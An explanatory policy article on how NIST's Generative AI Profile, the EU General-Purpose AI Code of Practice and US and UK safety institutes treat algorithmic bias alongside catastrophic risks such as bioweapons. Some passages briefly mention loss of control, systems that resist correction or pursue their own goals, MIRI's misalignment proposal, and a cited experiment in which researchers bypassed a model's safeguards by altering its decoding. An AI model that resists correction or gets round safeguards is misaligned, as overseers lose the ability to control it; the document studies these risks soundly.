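# AI Risk Frameworks That Cover Both Algorithmic Bias and Catastrophic Risks

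## What a combined AI risk framework is

A combined AI risk framework is a risk-management document that covers both present harms and catastrophic risks from AI. Present harms are those people have already documented, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or abusive imagery. Catastrophic risks are possible events that would cause mass casualties or damage a whole society, such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help, or a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have put both into the same documents, addressed to the same companies.

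In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, published guidance on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, lists twelve risks. The first is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The sixth is harmful bias, which includes gaps in performance between groups of people that result in discrimination. A company whose model recruiters use to sort applications can therefore find advice in one document on racial discrimination against applicants and on users who ask the model how to grow a pathogen.

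One of NIST's suggested actions applies only to these two risks. It calls for independent evaluation, of a type and robustness proportional to the risk. A statistician with a set of test applications could evaluate bias, but evaluating the biological risk requires someone who knows how to grow a pathogen.

### The steps of risk management

The same procedure applies to both algorithmic bias and catastrophic risks, and it is much older than generative AI. *Risk management* (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out a sequence of identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment and monitoring. ISO offers it to organisations of any size in any sector as guidance only, so nobody can be certified for following it.

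Staff at the company with the recruiting customers, for example, identify risks by writing down what could go wrong and how. They then analyse the risks by working out how likely each one is and how bad it would be. For hiring, they might send the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the answers differ. For pathogens, they might run an uplift study, which compares what novices can do with and without the model's help.

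Evaluation, the next step, here means only comparing the result with the company's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to bear in pursuit of its aims. If the risk is too high, staff treat it by retraining the model, filtering its answers, restricting who may use it, or withholding it. After release, they keep monitoring the model because customers find new uses for it and attackers find ways around the filters.

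The European Union's version for the most advanced models, in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, follows the same order. The full text on this subject is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code identifies the large-scale risks, analyses each one, including an estimate of its probability and severity, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and returns to the first step. The process ends when every identified risk is acceptable, according to a summary by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

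Much depends on who sets that level, and in both the NIST and European systems the company writes the first version of the limit it must later keep to. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the parent framework that the Profile supplements, "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry rule sets one, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. European signatories also write their own acceptance criteria, but they must justify them, leave a safety margin, and report their reasoning to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models.

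### Guidance, codes and statutes

The same five steps can carry very different legal weight. Voluntary guidance carries the least. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the parent framework as voluntary and "rights-preserving", and a company that ignores it breaks no law. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) that companies that adopt NIST's practices may be able to cite them in their defence against later claims of negligence or bias.

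Guidance is also easy to change because no legislature has to vote on it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST reported on the framework's page in 2026 that a revision was under way.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, is a law that developers must follow. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start using fines to enforce the duties on general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

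The Code of Practice falls between the two. It adds no obligations of its own. Developers that sign and follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes offer, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

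### Likelihood times severity

To rank unlike harms, a company needs a common measure. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and the AI Act's definition has the same two ingredients. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives an expected loss:

expected loss per year = probability per year × damage if the event happens

A hypothetical example shows both the appeal of comparing risks by expected loss and the problem with it. Suppose using a model in hiring leads to 10,000 unfair rejections a year, and each costs the applicant an average of $1,000 in lost wages and extra searching. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose the model could also help someone carry out a biological attack that would do $100 billion of damage, and the company's best guess at the probability is 1 in 10,000 per year. That expected loss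 is also $10 million a year, so by this measure the two risks deserve equal attention.

But nobody knows that the probability is 1 in 10,000. That figure is the company's guess. If the company asked two specialists, one might say 1 in 100,000 and the other 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times higher.

| Yearly probability of the attack | Expected loss from the attack | Expected loss from unfair rejections |
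|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $10 million |

The expected loss from unfair hiring is ten times that from the attack if the first specialist is right, and a tenth as large if the second is. The ranking also depends on how the company handles this disagreement. If it trusts both specialists equally and averages their probabilities, it gets about 1 in 2,000 and an expected loss from the attack of roughly $50 million, five times the loss from hiring, because the low estimate adds almost nothing to the average. If it keeps its middle guess, the two risks tie. If it counts only losses that somebody has observed, it leaves the attack out.

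An audit of a few thousand applications could closely estimate the rate of unfair rejection within months, but waiting for data would hardly help to estimate the probability of an attack. Ten years without an attack would be about 99% likely if the yearly probability were 1 in 1,000 and 99.99% likely if it were 1 in 100,000. Both specialists expect a decade without an attack, so observing one would give almost no reason to prefer either estimate.

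The hiring figure is also less certain than it looks, in this case because it depends on what counts as damage. NIST notes in the Profile that a disparity between groups is a harm only relative to some baseline, and that people disagree about which baseline to use. A screening tool might treat one group worse than another and still treat both better than the human recruiters it replaced. NIST therefore chooses examples in which the system leaves someone worse off than they would have been without AI. This avoids the dispute in its examples, but a company that counted only such cases would record a smaller loss than one that counted every gap between groups. A figure in money also doesn't show who bears the loss or whether anyone can undo it.

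Framework writers have dealt with the uncertainty in ways that pull in opposite directions. NIST warned in 2023 that a risk nobody can measure is not thereby high or low, and then in the 2024 Profile kept to risks with existing evidence, setting aside speculative ones from more advanced future systems. Signatories of the European Code accept a precautionary principle for risks that the data do not yet allow anyone to assess fully, and their safety margin has to allow for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. In the invented example, the European approach would push the attack up the ranking. NIST's would depend on whether the company thought the evidence for it good enough to count. (The Code also accepts a verbal score or a cell in a grid, such as "unlikely" by "high impact", in place of a number.)

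### Who pressed for what

Because these estimates are so loose, it matters who takes part in the discussion. Civil-rights organisations and AI ethics researchers have done most of the advocacy on algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse treatment or performance for some groups of people. Their evidence came from hiring, lending, policing and face recognition, where they could point to particular people who had been harmed. Biosecurity specialists and national-security officials pressed for attention to weapons, while AI safety groups pressed for attention to both weapons and loss of control. For example, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) addressed the CBRN category in its response to NIST's call for comments on the draft Profile.

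American guidance included both strands from early on. Congress ordered NIST's parent framework in a 2020 law, and NIST credits both that law and the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. NIST also lists the management of harmful biases among the qualities of a trustworthy system. Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted by a larger and more mixed group. The European Commission counted over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions. Malta's data protection authority, in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), names AI safety experts and civil society organisations among the contributors.

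Groups with such different worries probably wanted places in the same document because they were worried about the same models. A general-purpose model can both rank job applicants and answer questions about virology, and one company trains it and decides when to release it. When the Commission announced the Code, it mentioned chemical or biological weapons, loss of control and risks to fundamental rights in a single sentence of a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

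In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI risk framework. Anyone who wanted American companies to test for a particular risk had good reason to get it included, because the risks listed might attract tests, staff and money. If people concerned with algorithmic bias or people concerned with catastrophic risks stayed out, they could expect those resources to go to the other group's concern.

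### What supporters hope for and critics fear

Supporters of a shared list hope that a company that sees hiring discrimination and pathogen advice side by side will be less likely to neglect either, and can compare what it spends on each. NIST makes the general case in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin about draft guidance on technology risk that covers topics from privacy to "super intelligence". It says that if staff describe different kinds of risk in common financial, mission and reputational terms, executives can "prudently allocate resources across competing risk types". The worked example gives a reason for caution, because the allocation depends largely on the probability someone chooses for the rare event, and a common scale can make that choice look like a calculated result.

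Critics fear that a framework written for both recruiters and virologists will contain only generic steps, such as establishing a policy, documenting the risk and reviewing it periodically. A company could take all of these steps and still release its model unchanged. NIST partly concedes this, writing that use of its framework alone will not bring about the necessary accountability or "provide the appropriate incentives". A shared list could also fail if one kind of harm takes up the effort while the other stays on the list but gets little attention.

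Telling these outcomes apart takes more than a look at the list. Four questions do most of the work, and each asks for more than the one before:

1. Is the risk listed? A mention costs the drafters little, though an omission can be telling.
2. Does a specific duty attach to it? "Consider impacts on different groups" leaves nearly everything to the company. "Compare error rates between groups before release" does not.
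3. Does anyone test for it, and by what method?
4. Can a bad result stop or change a release?

The answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the next, even within a single agency's work. In the 2023 framework, NIST advised that development and deployment should stop where severe harms "are actually occurring" or catastrophic risks are present, which is broad enough to cover a badly biased hiring tool as well as a weapons risk. In the 2024 Profile, NIST similarly suggested planning how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, but tagged the suggestion as relevant to CBRN information, information security and information integrity, and not to harmful bias.

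## NIST's Generative AI Profile: twelve risks in one list

Those tags come from the tables of suggested actions that fill about half of the Generative AI Profile, officially numbered NIST AI 600-1. NIST wrote it in response to Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. In NIST's usage, a profile applies the general framework to one setting or technology. NIST made this one "cross-sectoral" because a hospital, a bank and a recruiter may all build on the same language model.

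NIST drafted the profile quickly. It asked the public for information in December 2023 and published a draft on 29 April 2024, together with three other documents that the order required. NIST (2024) set a deadline of 2 June for comments and warned that it might not consider later ones. It released the final text on 26 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, less than eight weeks after the deadline.

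### The twelve risks

The list is alphabetical, so CBRN's position at the top doesn't indicate priority. In a footnote, NIST suggests that the risks could be grouped into failures of the model itself, misuse by people, and effects on society.

The model failures include confabulation, which is NIST's word for confident false output. An invented detail in a summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. NIST also groups harmful bias here, along with dangerous or violent recommendations (such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm) and "value chain" problems, which arise when a company builds on other firms' datasets or models and can't trace their origins.

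The misuse group includes CBRN weapons, disinformation, hacking, and obscene or abusive content, which covers sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who did not consent. NIST also puts "human-AI configuration" in this group, although its description is mostly about ordinary users who trust a system too much, avoid it needlessly or become emotionally attached to it. The societal group includes environmental damage and the copying of protected work. Privacy appears in all three groups because a model can leak personal data by accident, a user can extract it on purpose, and training on personal data affects people who never use the product.

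The full name of the bias category is "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", where homogenization means that outputs become too alike. One concern is what NIST calls an algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model for decisions such as hiring or lending and therefore make the same mistakes.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same model, and it always gives an applicant the same result, the chance is 20%. No employer has become less accurate, but one good applicant in five now can't get a job at any of them. If those applicants come mostly from one group, an error that looked tolerable at each firm has shut part of that group out of the market. This harm exists today and can spread across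 a society, so it doesn't fit well with the usual picture of bias as a series of small individual wrongs.

### What NIST left out, and what it left open

NIST left out the "speculative risks" of more advanced future systems, and the list does not include loss of control. A few actions in the profile are related to loss of control. One is to establish protocols for deactivating a system when necessary, and another includes autonomous agents in a list of security threats. But the actions for the twelve risks do not include checking whether a model resists correction or pursues goals of its own.

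NIST doesn't seem to have applied its rule about existing evidence evenly. The CBRN section opens with "In the future", and NIST acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond existing tools. It also reports that, in recent studies, language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. NIST therefore included weapons despite thin evidence of present danger, but left out loss of control. It does not explain this choice. The best defence is probably that researchers had run experiments on biological uplift, so NIST had studies to cite, whatever they found.

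The finding of minimal help was open to dispute even in 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* cited an OpenAI experiment in which experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of bioweapons planning. The differences were not statistically significant, but the studies so far were small, and small studies can easily miss a real effect. None of them had measured how much a model would help if someone trained it on virology papers for that purpose. The finding is also out of date. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released their strongest models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

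NIST gives almost no guidance on how to prioritise risks. Its only general advice is that organisations may wish to "allocate risk management resources relative to the severity and likelihood of negative impacts". It does not rank the risks, and it provides no scale for severity and no method for estimating the likelihood of something that has never happened. Companies can therefore reach opposite rankings, as the hiring example in the previous section showed.

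NIST's footnote about baselines leaves a similar gap for bias. Suppose staff at a benefits office give wrong answers to 10% of callers, whatever language the callers speak. A chatbot then replaces the staff and gives wrong answers to 2% of English speakers and 12% of Spanish speakers. The Spanish speakers are worse off than they were with human staff, as in the examples NIST chose.

Now suppose the chatbot is wrong for 6% of Spanish speakers. Everyone still gets better answers than before, but Spanish speakers get wrong ones three times as often as English speakers. NIST doesn't settle whether that gap is a harm. Its definition of the risk covers performance disparities that result in discrimination and doesn't require that anyone be worse off than without AI, so a company would have weak grounds for reading the footnote as permission to ignore the gap.

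In the biological studies, "minimal assistance" meant minimal compared with a search engine, just as harm from the chatbot meant harm compared with human staff. Both findings depend on what the person would have had without the model.

### From the April draft to the July text

NIST kept nine of the draft's twelve risk names and changed three. The draft's names appear in *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST’s new AI guidance* (DiAngelo, 2024) and in a summary by the accounting firm KPMG.

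| April 2024 draft | July 2024 final text |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

The second and third changes belong together. In the draft, DiAngelo found hate speech and stereotyping content in the same category as bias. In the final text NIST moved hateful content in with violent content, so the bias category now deals mainly with how a system represents groups and how well it works for them. The split makes sense, since filters that block slurs do nothing for an applicant whose dialect a model handles badly. Bias also rose from eleventh place to sixth, but only because H comes before T. (NIST missed one instance of the old wording. The footnote that groups the risks still refers to "Dangerous or Violent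 Recommendations".)

NIST redefined the CBRN risk when renaming it. The draft definition covered lowered barriers to "materially nefarious information" about CBRN weapons or other dangerous biological materials. The final definition adds "design capabilities" and extends the last category to dangerous materials or agents of any kind.

NIST weakened the text on monitoring between the draft and the final version. In the draft, NIST wrote that people "should" carefully monitor whether models can help with weapons planning and whether they have access to relevant data and tools. In the final text, it wrote only that such monitoring would enhance ongoing assessments of the risk. The practical difference may be small because the document is voluntary.

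NIST also cut the number of suggested actions by about half. The law firm Hogan Lovells counted more than 400 in the draft, and the final tables contain 212. A shorter list is easier to use, and which details NIST removed matters more than how many. An article in Tech Policy Press highlighted the draft's specific actions on bias, including those on multidisciplinary expertise, participatory methods and ways to evaluate discrimination. All three subjects are still in the final tables, where NIST asks companies to set up interdisciplinary teams, engage directly with communities their systems might affect, and measure performance across demographic groups.

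### Who commented

NIST's published list of comments on the draft has 82 entries, two of them from the same person. It includes five large AI developers and technology companies (Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), but not Google or Anthropic. At least eleven entries are from trade associations, representing industries from banking to music publishing. Two defence contractors also commented, as did Tennessee's attorney general with 13 other states.

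Both camps described in the previous section took part. At least nine submissions came from organisations that work mainly on risks from advanced AI, including Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Groups concerned with discrimination, privacy and consumer rights sent fewer. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition wrote jointly, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Queer in AI, Public Knowledge and the Data & Society Research Institute also sent submissions.

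The list is good evidence of who took part but not of who had influence, because it gives names and dates without recording which requests NIST accepted. Counting entries wouldn't help much either, since one entry may come from a trade association writing for hundreds of companies and another from one private citizen.

### What Johns Hopkins and MIRI asked for

According to DiAngelo, NIST had asked commenters whether the twelve risks were comprehensive, whether it should sort them into groups, and whether the actions were appropriate. The requests in two of the replies can be compared with the results.

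The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that "CBRN Information" was too broad because much information related to biological weapons is harmless. Anthrax, for example, is a natural disease of livestock as well as a weapon, and general facts about the bacterium don't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to attack. The center also considered the category too narrow, since some dangers have little to do with access to information. A model that ran laboratory robots might make a pathogen from scratch without telling its user anything, and one that tutored a novice through lab work would supply hands-on skill that published papers leave out.

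The Center therefore asked NIST to rename the category "CBRN Capabilities", to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, or to do both. It also wanted the definition to cover society-wide harms. The final title and definition include capabilities, which is close to the first request, but NIST kept the four kinds of risk together and put no severity threshold in the definition. The Center had also complained that "dangerous biological materials" was poorly defined and could include a reagent that causes a severe allergic reaction. NIST replaced that phrase with "other dangerous materials or agents", which is even broader.

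Of the Center's requests, the one about priorities is most relevant to the problem of a long shared list. The Center observed that organisations have limited resources for assessing risks, and it recommended that they start with the unacceptable ones instead of trying to assess every possible misuse of biology. It named two: models that make it much easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or now exist only in laboratories, and models that help create new pathogens able to start a pandemic. NIST prioritised neither. The final text mentions the design of novel harmful agents once, in a passage on specialised biological design tools, and gives it no special weight in the actions.

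The Center also wanted safeguards at every stage of a model's life. It cited four actions in the draft and objected that all of them concerned training data. NIST kept three in recognisable form, including one to review training data for CBRN information and remove it where appropriate. It dropped the fourth, a policy to keep such information out of training data altogether. The final tables also cover later stages, with suggestions such as checking how a system handles requests for help with weapons, testing whether users can get around its safeguards, and monitoring it for CBRN risks after release. Some of these may already have been in the draft, as the Center cited only the actions it wanted to criticise.

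The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the danger of AI systems escaping human control. Its main request in *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) was for a thirteenth category, "Misalignment", which would have added loss of control to the Profile. The category would have covered cases in which a system's objectives, actions or behaviour do not match what people value, intend or expect. MIRI warned that such risks could threaten human survival as systems approach and surpass human abilities.

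NIST did not add it, and the final text has slightly less on the subject than the draft. KPMG listed "misalignment of goals" among the draft's examples of bad interactions between humans and AI systems, and the phrase is missing from the final definition of that risk. An appendix still refers in passing to misalignment between systems and users.

Two of the safeguards MIRI suggested have counterparts in the final tables, where NIST calls for independent evaluations and lists model theft among the threats a company should assess. The tables leave out two others. MIRI wanted companies to evaluate their systems for agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue goals over many steps without supervision. It also wanted them to present a positive safety case for powerful systems, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use. A safety case would have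 put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the Profile has companies look for risks and respond to those they find.

Neither organisation should be credited or blamed for the outcome. The change to "capabilities" matches what Johns Hopkins wanted, but NIST received dozens of other submissions at the same time, and its own staff may have had the same idea. The refusals are easier to interpret. For example, NIST received a specific request to include misalignment and published its list without that category.

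### Counting the actions

NIST prints one or more risk tags beside each of the 212 suggested actions, which makes it possible to compare how much guidance each risk received. The table below counts an action once under every risk that appears beside it, so the first column adds up to 430, about two tags per action. The second column counts actions that carry a single tag. (One action also has a stray tag, "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the twelve risks and is left out.)

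| Risk | Actions with this tag | Actions with this tag only |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 73 | 24 |
| Human-AI configuration | 58 | 17 |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | 57 | 13 |
| Information security | 51 | 11 |
| Value chain and component integration | 36 | 10 |
| CBRN information or capabilities | 31 | 0 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 31 | 2 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 2 |
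| Intellectual property | 28 | 1 |
| Confabulation | 18 | 4 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | 14 | 0 |
| Environmental impacts | 4 | 3 |

Information integrity comes top largely because of how NIST organised the drafting. NIST consulted a public working group, which had more than 2,500 members according to a legal analysis on JD Supra, and limited it to four themes: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. Content provenance means tracing where text, audio or video came from and how people have altered it, for example by using watermarks to track it. About 35 of the 212 actions mention provenance, more than carry the CBRN tag. NIST says the actions mainly address the four themes, so the counts reflect the group's agenda more than how dangerous NIST thought each risk was.

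Under the theme of incident disclosure, NIST notes that an AI incident can affect one individual or occur in the aggregate, as with systemic discrimination. This matters for bias because a reporting system built around single dramatic events would miss a hiring tool that slightly disadvantages thousands of people. When the profile was published, no formal channel existed for reporting AI incidents of any kind.

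NIST admits that current testing methods may be inadequate or a poor match for the conditions in which people use a system. It describes several kinds of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful or faulty output. Members of the public can do this, and they work best in large groups. Some subjects call for specialists in fields such as medicine or biotechnology. A company could recruit members of the public to look for stereotypes in ordinary conversations, but it would need specialists to judge whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

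### Bias gets more tests, weapons get the stop button

The profile tags nearly twice as many actions with harmful bias as with CBRN. Thirteen actions are tagged only with harmful bias, and none only with CBRN. Fourteen have both tags, and two of those have no others. One is the call for independent evaluation mentioned in the previous section, and the other is a suggestion that companies work out where structured human feedback, such as red-teaming, would be most useful.

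NIST sorts the actions by the four functions of the profile's parent framework. The actions for the two risks are spread quite differently across those functions, and the difference is greatest in measurement.

| Function | Actions tagged CBRN | Actions tagged harmful bias |
|---|---|---|
| Govern (policies and responsibilities) | 13 | 12 |
| Map (context and possible impacts) | 4 | 9 |
| Measure (tests and monitoring) | 9 | 24 |
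| Manage (responses to risks) | 5 | 12 |

This is partly because NIST inherited its structure from the parent framework, which already had a heading for evaluating fairness and bias but none for weapons. Five detailed actions sit under the fairness heading, while the CBRN actions are scattered among general headings on safety, risk tolerance and monitoring.

The fairness actions are also the more specific of the two sets. NIST names benchmarks a company could run, such as Winogender Schemas, sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. It tells companies to look for data that can stand in for group membership, such as dialect. It also names formal measures of fairness, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Demographic parity requires a system to select the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the qualified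 people in each group, and equalized odds also requires it to select the same share of the unqualified people in each group.

A model can satisfy some of these measures and fail others. Suppose a model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 500 are qualified, and in the second 200 are. The model passes 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it passes 450 people from the first group and 240 from the second, so it fails demographic parity. NIST advises using such measures "where appropriate", but doesn't say which should take priority or how large a gap is acceptable, so a company could run all of them and report only the ones its model passed.

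Even so, this is far more guidance than a company gets on weapons. Of the 31 actions tagged CBRN, only eight mention CBRN or weapons in their text. The rest are general steps, such as drawing up acceptable-use policies or consulting stakeholders, that NIST has marked as relevant. None mentions biology or names a particular test. The most specific action is to draw up a test plan and response policy before developing highly capable models, and to check periodically for misuse of CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities. NIST leaves the company to decide what the test should consist of and what results should cause concern.

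The profile does more to address stopping a release for CBRN risks, however, than for harmful bias. It suggests three actions tagged CBRN that bear on this decision. One is the halting plan. Another, also tagged confabulation and dangerous content, is for companies to set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and apply them in "go/no-go" decisions on deployment. The third, also tagged confabulation, is to retrain or withdraw pre-trained models that perform outside defined limits. None of the 57 actions tagged harmful bias includes a release threshold or a plan to halt. The closest is to compare a system's outputs with the company's risk tolerance, but it doesn't specify what happens if they exceed it.

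A company that followed the tags literally would measure bias in detail but have no suggested point at which the results should block a release. For weapons, it would have a procedure for blocking a release but very little advice on what to measure.

I would not lean too hard on the tags, though.

Some of the tags are puzzling. A policy on backup copies of data and model weights has only the bias and homogenization tag. Whistleblower protection is tagged for CBRN and dangerous content, although it covers anyone who reports a violation of relevant law, which would include unlawful discrimination. The halting plan applies to any system that poses "unacceptable negative risk", so a company could use it for a badly biased hiring tool. At least four of the 13 actions tagged only for bias and homogenization are about homogenization, such as checking that a model hasn't been trained on too much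 machine-generated text. The number of actions is also a weak guide to effort, because a single serious biological test could take more work than a dozen reviews of training data.

NIST also lets each organisation decide which actions apply to it. A firm that buys a chatbot to screen applicants can measure how the tool treats different groups. But it has little reason or ability to test for pathogen advice, so it could reasonably skip most of the CBRN actions. Those matter mainly to the few companies that train the most capable models. NIST's AI Safety Institute published a separate draft for them in the same month, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which covers deliberate misuse and leaves bias to the Profile.

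## How US and UK government bodies separated security risks from bias

The misuse draft, NIST AI 800-1, came from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST. It was meant for developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could also be used to cause serious harm. Its advice, organised under seven objectives, included writing threat profiles (who might misuse the model, how, and with what impact), planning how to manage those threats, guarding the model against theft and having red teams attack it.

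The institute was concerned with the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, deception, sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults who had not consented. It put bias, discrimination and hallucination (which the Profile calls confabulation) outside the draft's scope and told developers to manage them under other guidelines.

The institute separated risks by intent rather than by whether they were present or catastrophic, since abusive images are already common. A recruiter whose screening tool marks down applicants from one group isn't misusing the tool, so the draft excluded that harm, along with accidents. NIST made this separation in the same month that it published a list containing both bias and weapons, and under the president who had ordered that list, so the separation began as a drafting decision before any politician had asked for it.

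### The objection to leaving bias out

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, and Data & Society, a research group that studies the social effects of technology, objected in a joint comment. Both belonged to the institute's consortium of outside partners. They warned that developers could take the exclusion as a sign to care less about misuse that mainly harms marginalised groups.

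Their most awkward point for the institute was that people can discriminate on purpose. Someone could retrain a model or get around its safeguards to spread stereotypes or deny one group its share of a resource. They cited an experiment in which researchers interfered with how a model picks its next word and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minority groups. That is deliberate misuse by the institute's own test, but a developer could think it is excluded as bias.

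CDT and Data & Society also argued that several misuses on the institute's list are themselves discriminatory. Intimate deepfakes mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people. They quoted an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are intimate images of people who did not consent, though that figure comes from a 2019 count, before today's image generators existed. Phishing attacks also affect some age groups more than others.

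Their most practical argument was that safeguards can work less well for some groups. Automated filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate than other images, and a tool for detecting abusive deepfakes could have a similar flaw. Suppose LGBTQ+ people appear in one in twenty abusive images, and the tool catches 80% of those images but 95% of the rest. It would catch just over 94% overall, yet miss abusive images of LGBTQ+ people four times as often as those of other people. A developer who never compares error rates between groups wouldn't notice the gap, even though developers are supposed to stop this misuse under the draft.

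The privacy group EPIC went further in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), describing bias as a security weakness in its own right. It argued that attackers can exploit a model's implicit biases to reconstruct its parameters or training data, and can inject new biases to change its results. For example, an attack on models used in financial services could change how people and firms trade and so destabilise a market. EPIC also pointed out that a skewed test could hide a misuse risk from the developer.

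EPIC's case is weaker than it looks because it seems to use "bias" for both statistical quirks in a model and worse treatment of some groups of people. A quirk that helps an attacker recover training data doesn't necessarily cause such treatment, so a developer could fix every quirk of that kind and still sell a discriminatory hiring tool.

None of the three organisations offered evidence that developers would read one document's scope as a ranking of harms. The draft was only a few weeks old in September 2024, so little or no such evidence could have existed.

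### One document cannot cover every risk

One argument for separating security risks from bias is that different risks need different work. CDT and Data & Society conceded part of this in 2024, when they wrote that developers need different experts, red-teaming tasks and benchmarks for different harms. The counts in the previous section also suggest this, since NIST covered bias and weapons in one document but included detailed tests for bias and only general administrative steps for weapons.

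The institute kept its limited scope in a second draft and explained it more clearly. CDT accepted the decision in a 2025 comment, this time without Data & Society, agreeing that covering every type of risk in one document would be impractical. It called the new draft a marked improvement and noted that much of the advice, such as anticipating risks, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, would also help reduce other harms, including discrimination.

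CDT's condition, set in bold type, was that the exclusion of some risks should not deter developers from continuing to mitigate them. For those risks, it referred developers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Generative AI Profile. CDT's remaining requests were about doing the security work well. It wanted independent experts, including social scientists who know how abusers make and spread intimate images; documentation that its intended readers could use; and monitoring that doesn't require staff to read users' conversations indiscriminately.

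This arrangement was reasonable in principle, since security specialists would get a focused document and bias would stay in the general framework. But it depended on NIST maintaining that framework with its bias provisions intact, which CDT could not guarantee.

### London and Washington change their institutes

The British government had moved first. When it founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it planned for the institute to study effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

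Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the change would sharpen the AI Security Institute's focus and protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them, but that the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the government's explicit removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. Both positions can hold if the AI Security Institute was already doing little on bias, because ministers would then have mainly removed a commitment rather than ended existing work. British equality and data-protection laws stayed in force, and separate regulators enforce them.

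The US change had a different rationale. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that censorship and regulation had for too long been used under the guise of national security. Earlier that year NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside partners, dropping "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asking them to help reduce "ideological bias".

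That last phrase changes the subject from unequal treatment of groups of people to political slant in a model's output. A chatbot could be neutral on every political question and still process one dialect less accurately than another.

### The order to revise NIST's framework

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 threatened the other half of CDT's bargain by ordering the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework. The plan justified the order on grounds of free speech, saying that government policy should not interfere with expression and that the AI systems agencies buy should reflect truth rather than a social agenda.

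How much the order affects the framework's treatment of bias depends on how literally NIST reads it. The clearest target is a heading in the framework's Govern function that gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. The heading for evaluating fairness and bias contains none of the forbidden terms, so NIST could leave it alone under a narrow reading. Under a broad reading, NIST would remove much more, possibly including the executive summary's warning that AI can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". NIST still displayed that summary beneath its notice of the order.

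NIST has not shown which reading it prefers. In late August 2026, its page for the framework still carried only a notice that a revision was in progress. No public draft seems to have appeared by early December, more than sixteen months after the order.

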